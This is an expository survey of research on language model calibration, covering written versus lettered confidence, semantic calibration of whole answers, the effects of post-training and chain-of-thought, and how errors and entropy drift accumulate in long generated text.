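Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people are often wrong. In the LessWrong comments on dynomight's post *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023), Sune accepted that if a model continued a story many times, the share of continuations with a given ending might be well calibrated. But Sune saw no reason why a number the model writes, such as "70%", should be well calibrated unless the forecasts in the training data were. justinpombrio added that a model imitating badly calibrated people ought to be badly calibrated, and that if people round their forecasts to the nearest 10%, the model will too.

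The objection is sound for written numbers. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52 for written percentages across their six base models, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for letters. They asked about each of the four options in turn, so the percentages should average 25%, and a model that always wrote 80% would have an ECE of 0.55.

Letters are different because no human confidence is being copied. In an exam with an answer key, "the next letter is B" and "the right answer is B" are nearly the same event. If $K$ is the letter in the key, $T$ the true answer and $x$ the prompt, then for any letter $a$

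$$|\Pr(K=a\mid x)-\Pr(T=a\mid x)|\le \Pr(K\ne T\mid x)$$

If answer keys are wrong 2% of the time, the probability that the key marks an answer as correct differs from the probability that the answer is correct by at most two percentage points. A model that cannot work out the answer still lowers its loss by spreading its probability over the letters according to how often each turns out to be right. Its probabilities then reflect its own uncertainty, whether or not the people who wrote the key were calibrated. The same holds for reference works that state a fact plainly.

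Rounding does less harm to calibration than justinpombrio feared. If events with true chances spread evenly between 5% and 15% all receive a forecast of 10%, about 10% of them will happen. The forecasts are less refined but still calibrated. Calibration does suffer at the ends of the scale, where a 3% chance is rounded to 0%, and from overconfidence, which rounding does not remove.

The puzzle also assumes that people are worse calibrated than models, but this is not clear. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) found that people in live quiz competitions were less accurate than models but generally better calibrated. However, quiz contestants are a small and unusual sample of the people who write text on the web.

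### A myth in 30% of documents

*AI Deception* (2023) uses the common myth that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis to illustrate how imitating text differs from modelling the world. If 30% of the documents that discuss the question repeat the myth, a model calibrated to text will give it a probability of 30% after a neutral prompt. This correctly predicts how the text will continue, but it is a poor estimate of the probability that knuckle cracking leads to arthritis.

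Now divide the documents by source. Medical references make up 20% of them and repeat the myth 2% of the time. The other 80% repeat it 37% of the time, which gives the overall 30%. If a prompt affects the answer only through what it reveals about the source $s$, then

$$\Pr(\text{myth}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid\text{prompt})\,\Pr(\text{myth}\mid s)$$

If the prompt opens like an entry in a medical encyclopedia, with wording 20 times as common in references as elsewhere, the odds that the document is a reference rise from 1:4 to 5:1, and the probability of the myth falls to $\tfrac56(0.02)+\tfrac16(0.37)\approx 8\%$. If the wording is chatty and ten times as common outside references, the probability of the myth rises to about 36%. If the prompt is a short story in which a grandmother scolds a child for cracking his knuckles, the myth may well be the most likely next line. All these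 probabilities can be calibrated to text, although the facts about knuckles are the same in each case. Under these assumptions, no prompt can lower the probability of the myth below 2%, the error rate of the best source.

Real models respond to signs of a text's source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents preceded by their web addresses. Adding the address of an invented fact-quiz site to the prompt raised accuracy on commonsense questions by six percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues saw a related effect after training a model to estimate the probability that it could answer a question. Its estimate for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

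*Truthful AI* (2021) predicted that scaling up GPT-3 would not stop it repeating common misconceptions, since a larger model would only get better at imitation. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on questions where the training objective does not favour the correct answer, and they did poorly. Yet when Kadavath and colleagues rewrote TruthfulQA as multiple-choice questions with lettered options, their large models were well calibrated on it, and larger models did not do worse. This may be because a myth offered as an option in an exam is usually the wrong answer, so imitating exams favours the correct one.

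Without such a setting, a model calibrated to text is calibrated about the truth only if the share of documents favouring an answer happens to match how often such answers are right. Suppose that 70% of documents favour one answer to each question in a set. The model will be 70% confident in that answer every time. Its confidence is calibrated about the truth if the favoured answer is right on 70% of the questions, but log loss does nothing to bring that about.

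The probability a model assigns to a whole sentence is an even poorer guide to whether the sentence is true, because it also depends on length, topic and wording. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each claim twice, once after a prompt describing factual statements and once after a prompt describing non-factual ones. If the two likelihoods are $q_1$ and $q_0$, and true and false claims are equally common, Bayes' rule estimates the probability that the claim is true as $q_1/(q_1+q_0)$. Anything that lowers both likelihoods by the same factor cancels. On true and false statements in eight languages, this method had an average ECE of 0.115 (using likelihoods adjusted for length), compared with 0.299 for raw likelihood rescaled to between 0 and 1. In Hindi its ECE was only 0.060, but true claims scored above false ones just 58% of the time, so the low error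 there is little evidence that the model could distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Population statistics

Many questions have a distribution of answers rather than a single right one. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have learned such distributions, using ten large datasets on health, income, crime and other features of the US population. A typical question is whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. The model's probabilities for the letters should match the shares of each answer in the survey. A score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the real one, and a score of zero means it is no better than a baseline that uses no information about the distribution, such as equal probability for every answer.

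The best open models averaged 22 on tasks with one personal characteristic, such as age, and 17 on tasks with two to five. These averages rose to 41 and 33 when the models had to choose a range for the probability itself, such as 0–5%. Post-training does not explain the low scores, because on the harder tasks each base model did no better on average than its post-trained version.

A model can score poorly here and still be well calibrated. Suppose that 20% of people answer yes to one survey question and 40% to another, and a model gives 30% for both. It is perfectly calibrated over the two questions together, but it scores 50 on the first and 0 on the second. Plečko and colleagues also calculated the score of a forecaster who gives every group the true overall rate for each task. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores 46. The models' estimates of the rates and of how they vary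 between groups are inaccurate, and a low ECE on exam questions does not guarantee that such estimates will be accurate.

The letter format also has its own problem, because few documents ask a yes-or-no question about "a person aged 16" and then give the answer of a randomly chosen teenager. A model could therefore predict text very well and still give letter probabilities far from the survey results. Asking for the percentage is closer to looking up a figure in a reference table, which may be why it produced higher scores.

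Plečko and colleagues tried to supply the missing text. They sampled people from two of the surveys, had another model write 2,500 short stories about them for each survey, and trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories with next-token loss. The stories contained the right frequencies, but the letter probabilities did not consistently improve. The models may have needed far more than 2,500 stories, or they may have learned the frequencies in a way that did not carry over from stories to questions.

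## Does calibration on tokens extend to the meaning of whole answers?

Most questions people ask a language model have no lettered options, so no single token stands for the answer. A base model asked for the capital of Australia may reply "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". The probability that it answers Canberra is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that give that answer, and there are too many to list.

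Sampling gets around this. Suppose 50 samples at temperature 1 come out as follows:

| Reply | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 19 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra." | 9 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 7 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 11 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney." | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 2 | Melbourne |

The Canberra group is the largest, with 35 of the 50 samples, so Canberra counts as the model's answer. The semantic confidence is that group's share of the samples, 70%, although the most common single wording has a share of only 38%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions whose largest group has 70% of the samples, that group is right 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

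Pretraining scores only tokens, so it is not obvious why calibration should extend to the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of an explanation and conjecture the rest.

### Tilting the top group

Write $B_x(z)$ for the group to which a reply $z$ to the prompt $x$ belongs. The probability of a group $k$ is the total probability of its strings:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

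Let $k^*$ be the most probable group and $v=\pi_x(k^*)$ its probability, which is what the sampling procedure estimates. If $y$ is the reference answer, calibration means

$$\Pr\big(B_x(y)=k^*\mid v=c\big)=c\quad\text{for every } c$$

$B$ can group replies by properties other than meaning. If it grouped them by their first token, calibration over the groups would be next-token calibration for the model's top choice. A model can be calibrated for one grouping and badly miscalibrated for another, and the theory is meant to predict the groupings for which it will be calibrated.

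The earlier argument about relabelling a predictor's outputs carries over, but the correction has to change. A model's confidence in Canberra is spread over many strings, so the correction multiplies the probability of every string in the top group by the same factor $e^{\tau}$ and then renormalizes. This is called a tilt. The factor may depend on $v$ but on nothing else about the question. Take all the questions with confidence $v$, and let $\kappa$ be the fraction of them on which the top group is right. The tilt changes the expected log loss on the reference answers by

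$$-\kappa\tau+\ln\big(1-v+v\,e^{\tau}\big)$$

The two terms arise as in the rescaling argument of Kalai and colleagues. The expression is convex in $\tau$, and its slope at $\tau=0$ is $v-\kappa$, so no tilt lowers the loss if $v=\kappa$, but a small tilt in the right direction does if they differ. Nakkiran and colleagues prove, for any grouping, that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no tilt of the top group lowers its loss.

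If the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the best factor is about 0.64, and it lowers the loss on the whole answer by 0.0226 nats. The same correction to a single yes-or-no prediction would lower the loss by the same amount. For an answer of ten tokens, the reduction is about 0.002 nats per token, so training pushes less hard against this error than against a ten-point error on every token.

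### Making the correction one token at a time

The equivalence does not establish whether training finds the tilts that would help. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the ones that are easy for the network to learn, as Błasiok and colleagues had suggested for ordinary predictors. A proof supports this in an idealized case. If small networks can represent a set of corrections, then none of those corrections can improve the network with the lowest loss among slightly larger ones. Real training does not find the lowest-loss network of a given size, so the assumption remains a conjecture.

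It is also unclear when a tilt is easy to learn, because a network has to carry it out one token at a time. A second theorem shows how. Let $g_i$ be the probability that the reply will end up in the top group, given everything written so far and the candidate token $z_i$. The tilted next-token probabilities are then

$$p'(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\ \propto\ p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\,\big[1+(e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\big]$$

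Suppose a reply starts with "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's" 40% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. Replies that start with "It's" go on to name Canberra 75% of the time, so the total for Canberra is 70%. To bring that total down to 60%, the network must multiply the three starting probabilities by 0.64, 0.73 and 1 and renormalize, which gives 34%, 39% and 27%. The factor of 0.73 is correct only if the network can predict, before naming any city, that a reply beginning "It's" has a 75% chance of ending in "Canberra".

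So the network must estimate which answer its own reply will give, but it doesn't have to estimate whether Canberra is the right answer. The theorem shows that a small circuit on top of the network could compute the tilted probabilities from such estimates. It is again a conjecture that ordinary training would build this circuit.

Nakkiran and colleagues simplify the condition for experiments. They expect a base model to be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Checking this requires no answer key, so researchers can in principle predict a model's calibration on questions that nobody has answered.

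The condition looks easy to meet for a short factual question, whether the model replies with one word or a full sentence, but hard to meet when the model has to reason its way to an answer. The argument also depends on log loss, so it applies to pretraining and SFT. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't rule it out.

Strictly, the theory covers only text from the distribution on which the model trained, and nobody pretrains a model on trivia questions alone. To be calibrated on trivia and arithmetic separately, a model must also be able to tell them apart, which is easy for such different datasets. Otherwise, it could be calibrated overall while being overconfident on one and underconfident on the other. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, because its questions target common misconceptions and so are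 not typical of the training text.

### Over 650 evaluations

They tested the theory in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The evaluations used four datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level math problems. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and SimpleQA's makers selected theirs to be hard for OpenAI's models of the time. They took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, put five solved examples in the prompt and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1.

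The examples set the style of the reply, which was a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer. In the sentence style, the examples varied in structure so that the model would word the same answer in different ways. The measure of error was smooth ECE with a fixed width of 0.05, which is roughly comparable to ordinary ECE with bins of the same width.

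Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The sentence result is more interesting because it shows that calibration holds even when the model spreads an answer over many wordings. The theory predicts this if the network can roughly predict its answer before it generates the wording.

Post-trained models were far less consistent, and many were overconfident. On OpenMathInstruct-2, calibration errors across the Qwen3 family, including both base and post-trained versions, ranged from 0.006 to 0.963. The error for the post-trained Qwen3 32B alone ranged from 0.077 to 0.924, depending on the style of reply. An error above 0.9 means the model gave nearly the same answer every time and was nearly always wrong.

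These comparisons mix many training recipes. A cleaner comparison uses the base model Mistral 7B, a version of it after SFT, and a version after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since SFT keeps the log loss of pretraining and DPO replaces it with a loss on pairs of answers. However, the comparison covers only one base model, and the SFT and DPO stages also used different data, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

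Nakkiran and colleagues also broadened their description of what breaks calibration, from "RL instruction-tuning" in their 2025 abstract to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The broader wording fits the evidence better because DPO involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

### Chain-of-thought and the weak plurality

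Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, made base models underconfident on both mathematics datasets. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer the same kinds of problem immediately, so the subject matter did not cause the miscalibration.

The direction of the error may seem odd, but it follows from how semantic confidence works. Suppose that each chain of reasoning has a 60% chance of reaching the right total, and that the mistakes scatter over many different wrong totals. Of 50 samples, about 30 will agree on the right answer, and no wrong answer will collect more than a few. The largest group is then right almost every time, but its share is only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always correct but won by a weak plurality. (Voting over samples, a standard way to raise accuracy,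 depends on the same fact.)

A calibrated model in this position would give the right answer in almost every sample. If the reference solutions always end in the right total, tilting the top group up to near certainty would lower the log loss by $\ln(1/0.6)\approx 0.51$ nats per solution. That is over twenty times the saving in the Canberra example, and about as large per token even when spread over 200 tokens of reasoning. A lack of incentive therefore probably doesn't explain why training leaves the error in place.

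The mechanism suggests a better explanation. To carry out the tilt, the network would have to favour first steps that lead to the right total, but it cannot identify those steps before it has worked out the total. The reasoning is useful for the same reason, because it lets the model reach answers it could not have produced immediately.

Post-trained models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. On the harder problems, many samples must have agreed on the same wrong answer, because scattered mistakes cannot explain the overconfidence.

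### Can a model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the theory's central condition directly. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and attached a LoRA adapter to each, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original network stays fixed. For each GSM8K question, they drew 50 samples from the base model, reduced each one to its final answer, and trained the adapter to produce such answers directly from the question. In the chain-of-thought condition, the adapter had to predict the answer the base model's reasoning would reach without generating any of that reasoning.

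They then measured the KL divergence between the base model's distribution of answers and the adapter's prediction of it, on questions held out from the adapter's training. A small divergence means the model can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers. Across the 15 combinations of five models and three styles, those with a small divergence were also the ones with a small calibration error.

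The relation between divergence and calibration error is based on only fifteen points from one dataset. Five of them come from chain-of-thought, which differs from the other styles in length as well as predictability. The most informative case may be the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. It had a high divergence and a high calibration error without chain-of-thought, so the relation is not entirely due to chain-of-thought.

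### No trend with capability

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend for semantic calibration. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often do not publish how much data and computation went into a model. Among base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence, accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

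For overconfident models, calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises because accuracy limits how large the error can be. The error is largest when a model gives the same answer in every sample, and it then equals one minus the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore cannot be overconfident by more than ten percentage points on average. Apart from this limit, the results showed little relation between accuracy and calibration error.

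### Long answers from post-trained models

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, the largest follow-up so far, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) appear to reach a different conclusion about reasoning. They collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 post-trained models, some of them built for extended reasoning. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They drew ten samples per prompt and measured confidence by how much the samples agreed. Agreement tracked accuracy well across models and datasets, while three other methods failed, including asking the model for a percentage. They conclude that semantic calibration persists in multi-step reasoning.

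Müller and colleagues describe the earlier work by Nakkiran and colleagues as limited to short answers, though it had included chain-of-thought on two datasets and found miscalibration there. The two studies may conflict partly because of how they measure calibration. Besides plots and ECE, Müller and colleagues compare methods by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which cannot detect consistent underconfidence. If accuracy always lay halfway between confidence and 100%, answers with 60% confidence would be right 80% of the time, yet the correlation would be perfect. Both studies include GSM8K, where Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence.

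The newer study also used a different question format. For multiple-choice questions, its models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so their mistakes could not scatter over many answers. The study excluded base models from this experiment because they did not understand the long-form task well enough. The results are good evidence that agreement is a useful signal in post-trained models, but they do not test the proposed mechanism, which makes no prediction about such models.

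### From samples to a number

Using the same samples to choose the largest group of answers and to measure its share biases the confidence upwards. If a model is equally likely to say Canberra or Sydney, the larger group averages about 56% of 50 samples and about 62% of ten. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this a winner's curse and propose choosing the answer on one batch of samples and measuring its share on another. They prove that both methods converge on the true value as the number of samples grows. The two methods hardly differ on easy questions, where one answer is well ahead, but on close calls using separate batches gives a smaller calibration error.

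Nakkiran and colleagues used the same 50 samples for both steps, which makes a calibrated model look slightly overconfident. This bias could have hidden slight underconfidence in the base models, but it could not have produced their good results by itself.

Wang and colleagues tried their method on five commercial models from different companies. On most combinations of model and benchmark, the held-out share was better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. They also stress that the quantity measures only agreement, so a model that repeats the same misconception in all 50 samples has a semantic confidence of 100%.

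Counting samples is one of several ways to turn groups into probabilities. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares seven and finds no single best one. The choice can greatly change the probabilities. Suppose nine of ten samples say Shylock and one says Jessica, and the model finds each individual string about equally likely. Counting gives Shylock 90%, while a measure that averages the likelihoods within each group, ignoring the group's size, gives about 50%.

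Lamb and colleagues also report that "base models" are poorly calibrated on the meaning of their answers, but they use the term for instruction-tuned models before any recalibration. They tested post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so their finding does not directly contradict the earlier result. Much of the literature they criticize also samples at a fixed temperature such as 0.5, which would inflate the confidence even of a model calibrated at temperature 1.

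Any measure of confidence in the meaning of an answer needs a way to group replies that mean the same thing. In the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, another language model, Qwen3 14B, grouped replies to trivia and factual questions. It first reduced each reply to a short answer, then compared pairs of answers to determine whether they matched in meaning. Separating "Seattle" from "Seattle, WA" would make the measured confidence too low, while merging two different people with the same surname would make it too high. Base models were also calibrated on mathematics problems with brief answers, where simple text matching was enough, so the main result does not depend on using a model to group answers.

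### Only the top answer

Semantic calibration as defined here concerns only the largest group and ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) also maps replies to meanings, so that "Very harmful, so five" becomes a rating of 5, but it requires the whole distribution over ratings to match the observed frequencies.

The difference matters whenever some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to a rating of 5, 30% to 4 and 30% to 3, but the true rating of such texts is 5 in 40% of cases and 1 in the rest. The model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated. If the penalty for a mistake is its distance from the true rating, 4 is the best answer according to the model's distribution, but the best answer is actually 1. Tomov and colleagues found language models miscalibrated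 in this stronger sense on many tasks, and the ordinary ECE was a poor guide to how much correcting the distribution would improve the output.

Nakkiran and colleagues did not expect base models to pass this stricter test. Correcting a whole distribution requires a separate tilt for every group, chosen based on the probabilities of all the others. A network cannot learn that many corrections from any realistic amount of data, and when there are many possible answers, even estimating the error is impractical.

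The ranking of base models also changes with the kind of calibration. Of the six models Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, Qwen3 30B had the lowest calibration error on answer letters, but its ECE was 0.133 when it was asked whether a proposed answer was true. Gemma 3 27B, the worst on letters, had an ECE of only 0.043 on this question. Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE, 0.021, but its Brier score of 0.188 is what a model would get by answering 25% every time, since a quarter of the proposed answers were true.

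## Does accurate next-token prediction make long generated text accurate?

A base model can answer a trivia question in a few tokens, but an essay or a program may take thousands. The model samples each token based on everything it has written so far, so its own mistakes become part of its input.

### Sampling one token at a time

If a language model's conditional probabilities were perfect, longer text would not be less accurate. Suppose half of the correct continuations of a sentence are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". A program that drew each word independently, according to its overall frequency in that position, would write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. The language model would draw "New" or "Los" first and then draw the next word given that choice, so it would write each city half the time.

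If every next-token conditional is correct, the chain rule gives a text of any length its true probability. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token conditionals can represent any distribution over sequences. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) notes that sampling at temperature 1 adds no further error, even when the conditionals are wrong.

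Prompting relies on the same property. A user fixes the opening tokens, and the model samples the rest from its distribution over texts that begin that way. The title of a soup recipe and the first line of a sonnet give different conditional distributions of the same model, so it can write either text without retraining.

A sample is correct in this sense if it follows the distribution of the text being modeled, whether or not its claims are true. A perfect model of web text would still generate the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis as often as it appears on web pages.

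### How small errors add up

Let $P$ be the true distribution over texts of $n$ tokens and $Q$ the model's. The KL divergence between them is the sum of the divergences at each step:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, drawn from real data. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use this identity to show that training on next-token log loss also minimizes the divergence over whole texts. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits how wrong the model can be about any event $A$:

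$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

The event can be any property of the finished text, such as whether a program compiles or a story contradicts itself. If the model loses 0.01 nats per token, less than half of what it would lose by being ten points overconfident on every token, the bound is about 7 percentage points for one token, 22 for ten and 71 for a hundred. At 200 tokens it reaches 100 points and no longer limits the error. To keep the bound at 7 points for 1,000 tokens, the model could lose only 0.00001 nats per token.

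Some models come close to this bound. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* describes a model that writes exactly like the true source except for a small chance, at each step, of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is 1%, the model gives each token of human text about 99% of its true probability, which adds about 0.01 nats per token to its loss. But 63% of its 100-token texts switch to random words before the end. Human texts never do, so the two rates differ by 63 percentage points, close to the bound of 71.

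This model would also do very well on a test of next-token calibration, because tokens to which it gives a probability of 69.3% would come next about 70% of the time. The test wouldn't reveal the model's fault because the KL formula averages over passages from real text. No real passage starts with random words, so what the model does after random words has almost no effect on training or test results.

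Whether training can keep error from growing with length depends partly on what the network can represent. Rohatgi and colleagues discuss an earlier result that if the network can represent the true distribution, next-token training on enough data gets whole sequences nearly right, with an error bound that does not depend on length. If the network cannot represent the true distribution, the error can grow with length even when the network could have represented a good approximation. They prove that, in the worst case, no objective that adds up losses token by token can prevent this growth.

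Xu and colleagues conclude that the trained model's approximation error stays within a constant factor of the best available model's at any length, which seems more optimistic. But they measure error by KL divergence, whereas Rohatgi and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which has a fixed maximum. Even the best available model's KL divergence usually grows with length, so staying within a constant factor of it doesn't guarantee good long texts.

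### Do models recover from their mistakes?

According to a popular argument, small per-token error rates make long outputs unreliable. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token texts are free of errors, and the share shrinks as texts get longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models write coherent documents of several pages and often correct themselves. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. The paper cites an estimate that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context, and argues that local syntax and the accumulating context constrain the rest. If those 9% have an error rate of 1% and the others 0.01%, about 91% of 100-token texts are free of errors.

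But error rates can also rise as a model reads its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as the words arrived one per turn. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

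To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even when the earlier answers had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less susceptible to this, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by earlier mistakes.

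Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict likely continuations. If so, the models' conditional probabilities may be quite accurate. A document with many arithmetic mistakes probably does contain more of them further on, and a model calibrated to text should predict that. But in generated text, the earlier mistakes came from the model's own sampling, not from a careless author. Conditioning on them makes the rest of the text worse, even if the conditional probabilities are accurate.

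Repetition can reinforce itself in a similar way. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that each repetition of a phrase made OpenAI's GPT-2 more likely to repeat it again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones.

### Entropy that drifts upward

We can use entropy calibration to measure this kind of drift without judging the quality of each text. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own texts equals its log loss on human text, $H(q)=L(p,q)$.

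We have reason to expect a model's entropy to match its log loss, because if they differed, a small change in temperature would lower the loss. Raising all of the model's probabilities to the power $1+\alpha$ and renormalizing changes the temperature. At $\alpha=0$, the slope of the log loss is $L(p,q)-H(q)$, the log loss minus the model's entropy. If entropy is higher than log loss, slightly sharpening the distribution would lower the loss.

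A network can make this correction for a single token after human text by scaling its final scores, and it should learn this scaling during training. For a whole text, the power applies to the probability of the complete text, so a network correcting one token at a time would have to predict how uncertain its own continuation will be after each possible token. This resembles the difficulty that Nakkiran and colleagues identified with chain-of-thought.

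The upward drift that *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* reported in 2019 appeared in all four models it measured. It gives the results as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss or entropy per word and can be read as a number of equally likely choices. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but after generating 700 words, its perplexity for its own next word was 61.2, a rise of 0.95 nats per word. The smallest rise, from 28.1 to 34.7, was in a model trained on news text.

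Because GPT-2's training data was not public, the researchers used New York Times articles as the human text. Some of GPT-2's rise could reflect its generated text drifting from news towards less predictable kinds of web text. This would not explain the rises in the other three models, whose training and test texts came from the same collections.

### Rare tokens and the limits of scale

Cao and colleagues use a simple model to show how a drift like this could arise and whether more data would remove it. The model counts the tokens in its training data and generates text by sampling tokens in proportion to those counts. If it samples a token that it saw only once in training, every later token comes from a distribution with higher entropy. The idea is that a network has learned little about what follows a rare token, so after writing one it predicts poorly, which leads to still stranger text.

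If each step has probability $q$ of drawing such a token, and drawing one raises the entropy of each later step by $C$ nats, the average excess entropy at step $t$ is about $qtC$, as long as $qt$ is small. With $q=0.001$ and $C=2$, the excess is about 0.2 nats by the hundredth token.

The chance $q$ of derailing is the share of training tokens that occur only once. The frequency of the $i$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/i^{a}$, a power law, so with $m$ training tokens, $q$ shrinks in proportion to $m^{1/a-1}$. With $a=1.5$, ten times as much data cuts $q$ by a factor of 2.2. With $a=1.1$, the factor is only 1.2, and as $a$ approaches 1, more data hardly helps, because it keeps adding new rare words. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare concepts in text behave the same way.

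They then measured four families of base models (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories from a writing forum and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each. Each example began with 128 tokens of human text, and the models generated up to 1,024 more. Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own continuations rose.

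The researchers fitted a power law to show how the gap between entropy and log loss changed with model size. An exponent of zero means that the gap is no smaller in larger models.

| Text | Power-law exponent $a$ | Predicted scaling exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
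| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that the error is proportional to $m^{-0.10}$. Cutting the error to a tenth requires $m^{0.10}$ to grow tenfold, so $m$ must grow by a factor of $10^{10}$, or ten billion. The factor is about 50 million for an exponent of −0.13 and about 700 for code, where the exponent is −0.35.

The match between prediction and measurement is suggestive, but it rests on three datasets, and the formula strictly applies only when $a$ is above 1, which excludes Wikipedia. The theory also concerns the amount of data, whereas the experiment varied the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues link the two by assuming that developers scale both together, but the Pythia models were all trained on the same text.

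The newer families improved faster with size than the older ones. Cao and colleagues speculate that this comes from a late pretraining stage that uses better and less varied data. If so, the exponents depend on training choices as well as on the statistics of language, and may differ for later models.

Cao and colleagues also printed passages that Qwen2.5 14B wrote at different levels of entropy. The lowest-entropy passages were repetitive or copied from the training data, such as a long numbered list of tropical storms. The highest-entropy passages, at about 5 nats or more, were incoherent. Passages near 2.5 nats were fluent, and the researchers call them high quality, but fluent text can still be inaccurate. In one of these passages, a game show debuts on August 13 and "the following evening" is August 19.

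### Why not choose the most probable text?

Sampling occasionally draws a bad token, but always looking for the most probable text can produce writing that is unlike ordinary text. Ahmed and Singh explain the problem with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence of 20 flips is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. Each sequence with 13, 14 or 15 heads is less likely, but there are so many of them that together they account for over 53% of the probability. The all-heads sequence is therefore atypical even though it is the most probable. Ordinary writing likewise contains many mildly surprising words, and text without any is bland.

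Holtzman and colleagues saw this when they used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them. GPT-2 continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. When the search kept 64 or more candidates, generation stopped immediately. An immediate stop with a probability of one in a million can still be more probable than a long text, because the joint probability of many tokens is tiny even when each token is likely.

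The problem is milder in tasks such as translation, where the input constrains the output more, but very thorough searches have caused similar failures there too.

### Trading coverage for coherence

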